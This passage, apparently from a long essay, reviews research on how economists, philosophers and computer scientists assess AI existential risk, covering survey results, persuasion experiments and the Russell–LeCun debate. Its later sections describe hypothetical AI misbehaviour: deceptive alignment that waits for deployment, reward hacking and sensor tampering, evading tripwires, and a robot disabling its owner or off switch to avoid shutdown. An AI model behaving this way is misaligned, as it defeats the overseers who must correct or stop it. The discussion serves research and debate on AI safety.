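The fourth part isolates disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. It is calculated by assigning both forecasters the same growth rates, 7.6% under rapid progress and 2.24% otherwise. These rates are averages of their forecasts, weighted by the probability each gives the scenario. A then expects overall growth of 4.4% and B expects 2.8%. This difference comes only from their probabilities and contributes a variance of 0.65.

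For the real data, the team fitted a curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and for rapid progress. From these they derived a third curve for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. The economists' results look nothing like the example:

| Share of variance from | Invented example | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, labour-force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
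| Own uncertainty about effects | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about pace | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Differing views about AI's economic effects account for about fifty times as much of the disagreement between economists as differing views about how fast AI will advance. The AI experts' forecasts show the same pattern.

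Combining the slow and moderate scenarios could have biased this result by putting some of the economists' disagreement about pace in the row for effects. They disagreed widely about the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 17% to 60%. The bias is probably small, because the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points in forecast growth to 2030. If the slow scenario's share of the combined category varies between economists with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 0.03 of the total variance of 2.2, or 1.5%, is in the wrong row.

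The choice of scenarios matters more. Disagreement about pace can produce different growth forecasts only if growth differs between the scenarios. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 points. If both thought it would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 2.6. A survey with a more extreme top scenario might therefore have found that pace mattered a good deal. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, which limits the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth.

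### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion by comparing published forecasts. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), he wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In a companion piece, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), he pointed out that two of the best-known academic forecasts effectively assume that AI will get no better. Daron Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add about 0.06% a year to productivity, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast about 1% a year. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines eventually do everything, and forecast that output will triple in 15 years.

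AI Frontiers' commentary *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) understates the published range. It calls the difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's most extreme scenario of 18% "25-fold", but the 0.71% is a total for ten years and the 18% is an annual rate, so the real ratio is about 250. Slow adoption alone could hardly explain a gap that large if both economists were picturing the same AI systems.

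Both conclusions can be right, because they concern different people and different levels of AI progress. Cunningham compared authors who had each chosen their own assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three scenarios, which leave out both ends of the published range. Acemoglu assumes less progress than the slow scenario, and Korinek and Suh's full automation goes beyond the rapid one. Cunningham's evidence is also mixed. He notes that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect rapid progress in AI and fairly flat economic trends, the same combination Karger and colleagues found. He adds that the flat trends could come from averaging the forecasts of people who disagree.

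A direct test would ask Acemoglu, Korinek and others who have published forecasts to forecast growth under one detailed scenario, with full automation of research and physical work. If their numbers converged, Cunningham would be right about them. If one still expected 3% growth and another 18%, the dispute would be about economics. The scenario would have to specify thinking and physical work separately. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people who picked the same scenario may have imagined different abilities, and that this would count as disagreement about effects. They think the problem is small, because the written reasons suggest that most people who departed from the descriptions made the same change, imagining better software and worse robots.

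Repeated surveys would also help. In February 2026 a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main survey, but forecast 3.0% growth to 2030 under that scenario, compared with 3.3% in the main survey. This fits the view that economists can change their minds about AI but not about growth, though the two samples contained different people. AI Frontiers suggests watching the economy. Rapid spread of AI into heavily regulated work such as health care would mean that economists who stress slow adoption were wrong about economics. Those who doubted that AI could automate research will have been wrong about AI if scientific output starts to rise with spending on computing instead of the number of scientists.

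The survey's presentation may also have held the forecasts down. Respondents saw a chart of past data beside each question, and Karger and colleagues say this may have kept their forecasts too close to the past figures. The team didn't randomly hide the chart from some respondents, so the chart's effect is unknown. In the AI Impacts survey, changing only the wording moved one forecast by 17 years. Karger and colleagues also concede that their rapid scenario may be milder than what some people in the AI industry expect.

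### No question about catastrophe

The survey contains no question about extinction, loss of control or AI systems with unintended goals. Its opening questions ask how far AI will change society, growth, employment, inequality and policy, and none of the answer options describes a catastrophe. The six policies it covers include retraining, a basic income and a tax on heavy AI electricity use, but none is a safety rule. The closest item asks whether experts in 2030 will agree that AI systems generally carry out requests correctly and avoid obvious harms, but a pessimistic answer could mean only that the respondent expects software to stay unreliable.

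Extinction comes up only in the instructions, which told respondents to enter −100% for growth at "the corresponding percentile" if they thought a question might become meaningless, for example because human economic activity had ceased. The survey asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so an economist who shared the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% would never have to enter −100%. Her 10th percentile for growth around 2050 under rapid progress might drop from 1.0% to about 0.3%, but someone worried about a long slump might enter the same figure.

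The same instruction does allow a rough upper limit on how many economists saw a substantial chance of economic activity ending by 2050. At least three quarters of them entered 0% or more as their 10th percentile for that question. If they followed the instruction, no more than a quarter can have put that chance above 10%, even with rapid progress. Among the AI researchers, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The comparison is loose, because the researchers' question had no date and the economists may have ignored a possibility mentioned only in the small print. The growth forecasts also would not reveal a future in which the economy grows but people have lost control of it.

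Some economists know the argument. One wrote that under rapid progress "humanity could lose control", either of AI systems or of global stability, and that growth might fall to zero as a result. Others listed existential risk among the things that could hold growth back. These comments don't show how many economists believe the argument.

The survey therefore measures how far economists accept the idea of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It cannot measure whether they accept the AI risk argument, because it covers only the first of that argument's four steps, that AI becomes very capable. An economist could consistently expect 3.5% growth and a 20% chance of losing control of AI, or 10% growth and no danger. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the New York Times on economists' shift from near-dismissiveness to taking the threat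 seriously, but that shift concerns jobs.

Nobody appears to have published a poll of economists as a profession on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls prominent American economists, but the AI questions that Karger and colleagues describe from these polls are about growth and unemployment.

### Philosophers

Even less is known about philosophers. The main polls of the profession are the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, and neither has a question on AI risk. The 2020 survey did include questions on whether current or future AI systems are conscious, and whether a person would survive having their mind uploaded to a computer. Both surveys included a question on whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves. That question bears on the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom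 intends his defence of the thesis to hold under either answer, so the results don't show who accepts it. No later poll of philosophers in general seems to have covered AI risk.

The closest thing to a figure for philosophers comes from a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. People who worked on the philosophy of AI or in other speculative areas put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while people in technical AI research put it at around 7%. The first group included people who were not philosophers, and people who choose to work on the future of AI are more likely than most to think that it matters, so these figures are not good evidence that philosophers worry more than engineers. The answers also predate today's language models by several years.

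That leaves published papers, which are a poor guide to what a profession believes. A philosopher can't easily publish an article that only endorses the AI risk argument but can publish a new objection to one of its premises, so critics may be overrepresented in the journals. But philosophers who think the whole subject is silly may never write about it. Counting papers for and against would not show which effect is larger.

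Researchers have asked computer scientists for a probability of catastrophe, economists for growth rates, and philosophers for neither. These surveys therefore can't show which field is most sceptical, or whether wording explains any difference. A useful survey would draw random samples from all three fields and ask everyone for a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises. It could also randomly vary whether respondents first read about a faulty reward, an incomplete contract or a final goal. Adding a question to the next PhilPapers survey would be cheaper, but those surveys ask people which view they accept or lean towards, not how probable they think it is. A philosopher who leans against the argument might still give it a 5% chance of being right, the same figure as the median AI researcher.

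## Tests of whether readings and arguments change researchers' minds

A few teams have given people arguments for AI risk to read, hear or debate and recorded their reactions, because survey answers do not show what would change a respondent's mind. Most of these studies are small, and nearly all the texts they compare differ in content as well as framing.

### What machine learning researchers liked

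In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns describe a pilot with about 28 researchers, picked at random from those with papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Each researcher went through eight introductions to AI safety, about three and a half hours of material in total, and rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

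Four of the texts came from the established AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano gave an overview of alignment research, and Gates summarised interviews with about 100 AI researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why alignment could be hard with current methods. Carlsmith presented his argument about power-seeking in a talk.

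| Author | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Gates | 2nd | joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Bowman | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | 3rd |
| Schulman | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
| Russell | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
| Christiano | joint 6th | not ranked | joint 4th |
| Cotra | joint 6th | joint 6th | joint 4th |
| Carlsmith | 8th | joint 6th | 8th |

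Gates and Burns combined the three scales and ranked Steinhardt first, then Gates and Bowman, then Schulman and Russell. The researchers tended not to like Cotra's essay, and liked Carlsmith's talk even less. The order at the top is uncertain. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 29% of the time. The commenter did not account for the same people having rated both texts, but doing so would make the gap convincing only if the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated.

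In their written answers, researchers said they wanted to hear from people who work on AI. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear, and they asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. An author could address some of these complaints by dropping the philosophical vocabulary and keeping the argument, but rewording would not satisfy the demand for evidence. Researchers also found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's and Schulman's but agreed with it less, so they were probably reacting at least partly to its claims.

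### The winning text

The top-rated text was the introduction and first three essays of Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series about risks from future machine learning systems. Steinhardt contrasts two ways of thinking, Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from failures in present or past systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach consider the limit of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system, such as Bostrom's machine that single-mindedly makes paperclips.

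Steinhardt writes that the Engineering and Philosophy camps both expect misaligned objectives to become a bigger problem, but that Philosophy is more confident of this and thinks such objectives could threaten humanity's existence. Committed engineers tend to find Philosophy confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most Engineering work misses what matters for long-term safety. Steinhardt puts the typical machine learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%.

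The researchers who complained about philosophy gave their highest marks to Steinhardt, who thinks they underrate it. This may be partly because he argues from their own field's history. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he describes neural networks trained on certain logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps, they got every training example right and almost every new problem wrong. After about 100,000 steps, their score on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. He dates four such breaks with past trends to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that anyone who extrapolates trends should expect them to break more and more often. He concedes that his choice of examples was probably somewhat biased towards recent ones.

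Steinhardt defends thought experiments in general in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, then works through one in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*. In it, a system in training already has its own goal and can plan ahead. If it acts on that goal, training will alter it, so it does better by behaving as its designers want until they deploy it, and only then pursuing its own goal. Steinhardt gives several reasons to doubt this story, including that it isn't clear why training would produce a system that maximises any reward of its own, and that detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. He still expects that something similar could happen. In a separate post, *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gives thought experiments half the weight he gives to evidence from current systems.

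Several commenters on the pilot objected that the winning text hardly argues for existential risk, so researchers could like it without accepting anything controversial. They are partly right, since Steinhardt doesn't argue that people would lose control for good. But he does describe a system with unintended goals that acts to protect them, which is the middle of the AI risk argument. The researchers rated the introduction and three essays as one item, so we can't tell whether the essay on deception raised or lowered the score.

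A more basic problem is that Gates and Burns did not measure whether any text changed a reader's estimate of the risk. A researcher may have enjoyed Steinhardt's essays without changing their opinions, and another may have hated Carlsmith's talk but still raised her estimate from 1% to 3%.

The researchers also knew who had written each text. Steinhardt's reputation in the field may have helped him, but it cannot explain the whole ranking. Christiano, who has published influential machine learning research, ranked near the bottom for how much respondents liked the texts, while Gates, who is not an AI researcher, ranked near the top. Gates had other advantages, including that the talk was about people much like the audience. Gates's name also appeared throughout the survey, and respondents could easily infer that both organisers supported AI safety work. Gates doubts that this made much difference,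 because respondents criticised the texts freely.

Everyone read the texts in the same order, with Carlsmith and Cotra right after Steinhardt, so the comparison with him may have hurt them. Shuffling the texts and randomly swapping the authors' names would have separated the effects of order and name from the effect of the writing.

### Objections in conversation

The interviews Gates summarised were held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates's team released 83 transcripts and announced them in *"AI Risk Discussions" website*. The researchers were divided on both arguments Gates presented: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

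Some researchers who rejected the argument about unintended goals thought ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem, or that testing would catch faults before release. Others said that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment need not be perfect. The most common replies to the argument about shutdown were that designers would not choose an objective that created an incentive to avoid it, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen researchers said they were more concerned about misuse than about misaligned AI.

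These objections dispute the content of the argument. A researcher who says testing would catch the fault has understood the argument but denies that people would fail to correct the system. Exposure may matter more for people who think advanced AI will never arrive. Thirty interviewees said this at some point, and nine of them eventually gave a date or range of dates when it might. Some may not have considered the question before.

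When Gates's team followed up five to six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Those effects are large for a single conversation, but they are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect need not mean greater worry. Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

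### Readings assigned at random

Field's survey, which drew on some of these interviews, also included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages. One was an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which had also been in the Gates and Burns pilot. Another came from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of technologies other than AI. A third came from a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with Field's nine statements before and after reading.

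Participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Their concern about catastrophic risks rose slightly after the readings, but the data were too weak to show that any passage had caused the change. Their reasons for finding passages implausible were like those given in the pilot. One participant saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field takes the similar responses to such different passages as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and may resist changing them.

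The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided. Ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between ratings before and after the reading, the changes would have a standard deviation of 1.19 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.75. The difference in average change between two groups of 22 would then have a standard error of 0.75 × √(2/22), or about 0.23.

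Field's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level only if the true effect was at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Pooling the three risk passages and comparing them with the control would lower this only to about 0.52. If a passage persuaded one reader in four to move by one step, for example from "agree" to "neutral", the average change would be 0.25 points. That would be an impressive result for under five minutes' reading, but the experiment would probably miss it. Detecting it would take about 140 readers per passage.

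The 24 people who dropped out at the reading stage could also have distorted the comparison. If sceptics gave up on Aschenbrenner's scenario more often than on Joy's WIRED article, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Even a much larger experiment would not isolate the effect of framing, because Russell, Joy and Aschenbrenner make different claims.

The Harvard event of March 2026 provides a newer test, though not mainly of academics. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people gave their views before and after a talk by Nate Soares, a discussion that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people with little prior knowledge of the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates,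 and none raised them.

We would expect this if the arguments persuade newcomers, while experts have already taken them into account. But there were only ten experts. Among people who had read or heard "a great deal" about the subject, 22% raised their estimates. If experts did so at the same rate, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. The event had no control group, and Soares, the speaker, was one of the two people who ran the study. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers.

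### Eight weeks of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, so the organisers ran a follow-up in April and May 2023.

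For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

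The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, although their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their forecasts. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4, and only one clearly cited something learned about the arguments. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover. The project counted only extinction or an extreme, lasting collapse as a catastrophe, so it excluded futures in which people survive but have no power.

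Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed so much. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the others. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

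The two sides also disagreed about evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that sceptics typically doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

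The organisers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through the earlier tournament, so the participants were unusually hard to persuade. Most were forecasters rather than academics. The project is good evidence that disagreement can survive a full understanding of the arguments, but it doesn't show how common this is within a field. Small shifts are not unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects reported some change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

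### How to test framing alone

None of these studies tested economists or philosophers as a group, and no comparable experiment on either field seems to have appeared. The studies also didn't give people the same claims in different vocabularies.

Researchers have come closer to such a test on another subject. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Its counterarguments stayed the same, but some participants learned beforehand that it would try to change their minds, and others saw the exchange presented as a debate. Another group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, so the researchers could check how far beliefs would shift without any argument.

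A similar experiment on AI risk could begin with three versions of one text, all using the retailer's ratings agent and going through the same four steps with the same evidence and degree of confidence. In the version for computer scientists, the system would behave well in training to keep its parameters unchanged. In the version for economists, the agent would escape every penalty its principal could impose. In the version for philosophers, it would have an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goal. People outside the three fields could then list the claims in each version, and the organisers would rewrite the texts until the lists matched.

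The claims would be hardest to match in the economists' version, because it could not assume that courts can punish the agent or that the only harm is lost output. The computer scientists' version could draw on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann 2024), which makes the case for AI risk to machine learning readers. Gates was especially interested in testing that paper, but the pilot used shorter texts.

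The organisers would randomly assign researchers in each field to read one of the three versions, with authors' names removed, and measure their beliefs before and after. With equal numbers in all nine combinations of field and version, they could compare people who read their own field's version with people who read another field's. Each version and each field would make up a third of both groups, so differences in how well the versions are written and in how easily researchers in each field change their minds would cancel out.

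The experiment would need 324 people, 36 in each combination, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.25 points for a field's own vocabulary. This assumes that changes in belief vary as much as in the calculation for Field's experiment. Estimating the advantage separately for each field would take at least three times as many people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports answers from more than 500 AI researchers to two versions of a forecasting question, so large samples are possible in at least one of the fields.

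Each field would also need a control group that read about something else, because otherwise the organisers couldn't tell whether all three versions worked equally well or not at all. A second questionnaire some months later would show whether any change lasted. The organisers could also give some economists a text that used the same economic vocabulary but described a risk of lost output instead of a permanent loss of control. If economists accepted that version and rejected the original, they would be objecting to the claim rather than the wording.

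## How computer scientists argued over AI risk in print

Computer scientists first argued publicly about whether AI risk was too distant to bother with. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared it to overpopulation on Mars. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he granted that people might one day colonise Mars and die there of pollution, and that some AI systems might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. But he said this was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". In his own written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng added that nobody has landed on Mars and that AI is still very limited. According to Fortune (2016), he told a conference that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

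Ng made two independent claims, one about timing and one about usefulness. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disputed the claim about timing in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that a leading expert can be confidently wrong about what is far off. But it gives no reason to think that AI is close, and many other predicted technologies never arrived.

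Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" It used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results that September under a subtitle saying that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

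Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll contained no question about a threat. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that people who expected superintelligence later than that were not worried. Russell expected it later than that and was worried. Bostrom thought experts put too little probability on late dates, and his book's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being near. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and that more than half of those who replied put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

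They were right about the poll. Russell, who wanted work to start at once, could have chosen "more than 25 years", and so could anyone who agreed with Ng that the danger was centuries away. Their own figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe. Etzioni apologised in his response for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that everyone agreed on the need for data and that "time will tell", but he didn't defend using predicted dates to judge how serious the danger was.

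The claim that nothing useful could be done yet had more support among AI researchers. The blog Slate Star Codex discussed an early survey in which many AI experts accepted the basic argument about badly aligned goals, but 63% of respondents thought working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. More evidence that the danger was real would not have persuaded researchers to work on it if they thought it was too early to do anything useful.

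### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Three months before Etzioni's article, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had supplied something to do. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. They used a fictional robot that cleans offices to introduce five research problems:

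- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone, although people can rarely check its choices.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it uses in an office the harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor.

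Amodei and colleagues argue that reward hacking has general causes beyond careless design. A robot cleaning an office sees it imperfectly, so a reward based on what the robot sees can go up when it sees less. If a designer noticed that clean offices use more bleach and rewarded the robot for using it, the robot would pour bleach down the drain. The reward is also computed in a sensor or a chip, which a capable enough agent could tamper with. If the reward comes from a person, the agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward".

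Amodei and colleagues proposed remedies that a research group could build. A second AI system could search for situations that the first rates highly but a human would rate low. Designers could cap the reward, though a cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. They could also deliberately leave a weakness in the system as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploited it. Amodei and colleagues warned, however, that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and misbehave less conspicuously.

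Scalable oversight is the problem of training an AI system when fully checking its work takes too long to do every time. A cleaning robot's real aim might be a room that would please its owner after hours of inspection. Nobody can inspect every room for hours, so the designer trains the robot on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues suggest an experiment in which an agent sees its true reward on a random 10% of attempts, but researchers judge it on all of them. Over 1,000 cleanings, the robot would get about 100 real scores. It would have to learn from them when a lack of visible dirt is a good guide and when someone has swept the mess under the rug. The first tests could be as simple as balancing a pole on a cart.

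The five problems keep the older argument's gap between what designers want and what they reward, and the expectation that this gap will matter more as systems become more capable. The search for power also remains. Amodei and colleagues consider discouraging it by penalising an agent's "empowerment", which measures how precisely its actions can determine what happens next. An agent with a key to its room has more empowerment than one locked inside. They admit that the measure can miss what matters. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only log₂ 2 = 1 bit, because the agent has just two choices, to press it or not.

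"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out the claims that agents with almost any goal would seek power and that people would fail to stop them. It also described scalable oversight as a problem in which the owner judges a machine's work correctly whenever she has time to look. The older worry about machines whose work nobody could judge, however long they looked, later returned under the same name, and Field's survey used "scalable oversight" in that sense.

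Amodei and colleagues openly set extreme scenarios aside, writing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents and that doing so can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They described the risk of larger accidents as harder to gauge. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six co-authors, later defended thought experiments to machine learning researchers.

The paper changed the argument's content as well as its framing, so its success is weak evidence that computer scientists accepted the AI risk argument once someone put it in their language. It is stronger evidence that Ng's point about usefulness mattered, since the paper gave people experiments to run on existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the original paper's list of problems commonly cited, but compares three of the problems with real cases and finds aspects of them that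 the framework does not adequately address.

### A machine unsure of what people want

Russell used the vocabulary of machine learning but kept the stronger conclusion. He blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers fix an objective and the machine optimises it. He saw no hope of giving a machine the right objective in advance, and argued that engineers should instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and that leave alone the parts of the world whose value to people is unclear.

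A calculation shows why such a machine might accept being switched off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value this at +10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot announces its plan and lets her switch it off, she will stop it only if she wants to keep the papers, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by letting her use the switch, because it can learn what she wants from her choice.

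A robot that was certain of the +10 would gain nothing by waiting, and would do better to disable the switch if there were any chance of its owner pressing it by mistake. Uncertainty protects the owner only as long as she is a better judge than the robot. If she makes the wrong choice in a share *e* of cases, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better to act on its own if she errs more than 40% of the time. Once it has learned enough to be 95% sure that she wants the papers gone, it will override her if she errs more than 5% of the time. A machine that learns quickly would therefore need another reason to keep deferring, or would have to remain unsure about the things that matter most.

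### The coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a well-known argument against the idea that machines will resist human control. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American, argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. In LeCun and Zador's view, intelligence provides only the means to a goal. They cite orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live largely alone, and whose females do not seek dominance. They argue that AI systems have no survival instinct, because they never went through natural selection, and will serve whatever goals people set.

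Zador and LeCun separated intelligence from goals, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does, so they shared a premise with the people they were criticising. The two sides disagreed about instrumental convergence, which they debated in a Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell described a toy model in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, the robot's expected reward for carrying on is 0.99. Pressing a button that disables the person raises it to 1, so the best policy is to press the button, even if the robot has no survival instinct or wish to dominate. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

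LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could add a penalty for harming people, much as carmakers add brakes. In Russell's model, a penalty of 5 for disabling a person would reduce the value of pressing the button that does so from 1 to −4, so the robot would leave the person alone. LeCun added that designers could introduce more terms if something unforeseen went wrong. If these safeguards failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

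Zador then suggested, as a reason not to worry, that a truly powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch. The penalty for disabling people would not prevent this, so the robot would still expect a reward of 1. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A designer could penalise force fields as well, but would have to foresee every other way of protecting the switch. Zador's better point was that an optimal solution need not be a likely one. If someone asks for two numbers that add up to 4, 642 and −638 is a correct answer, but few people would give it. Russell's model shows what a perfect optimiser would do with that reward and those options, but we would need evidence about real training to know how often a system would find such a solution.

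Russell and LeCun even disagreed about what Facebook's own algorithms showed. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as proof that they notice and correct the mistake. Both were right about Facebook. LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective and that people must be able to change it. He saw their remaining disagreement as being about the risk of accidentally building a system too powerful to correct. The coffee example could not settle this last step of the AI risk argument.

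Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, mediated. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He wrote that dangerous machines were "not for tomorrow", but that it was hard to deny completely that an AI system might one day foil people's attempts to control it. He also worried that someone would use AI to gain power, even without superintelligence.

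Russell put the argument to LeCun in terms of rewards, policies and objectives, which are familiar to machine learning researchers. LeCun could follow every step, and he answered with claims about how engineers behave. Unfamiliar framing is therefore a poor explanation for his resistance.

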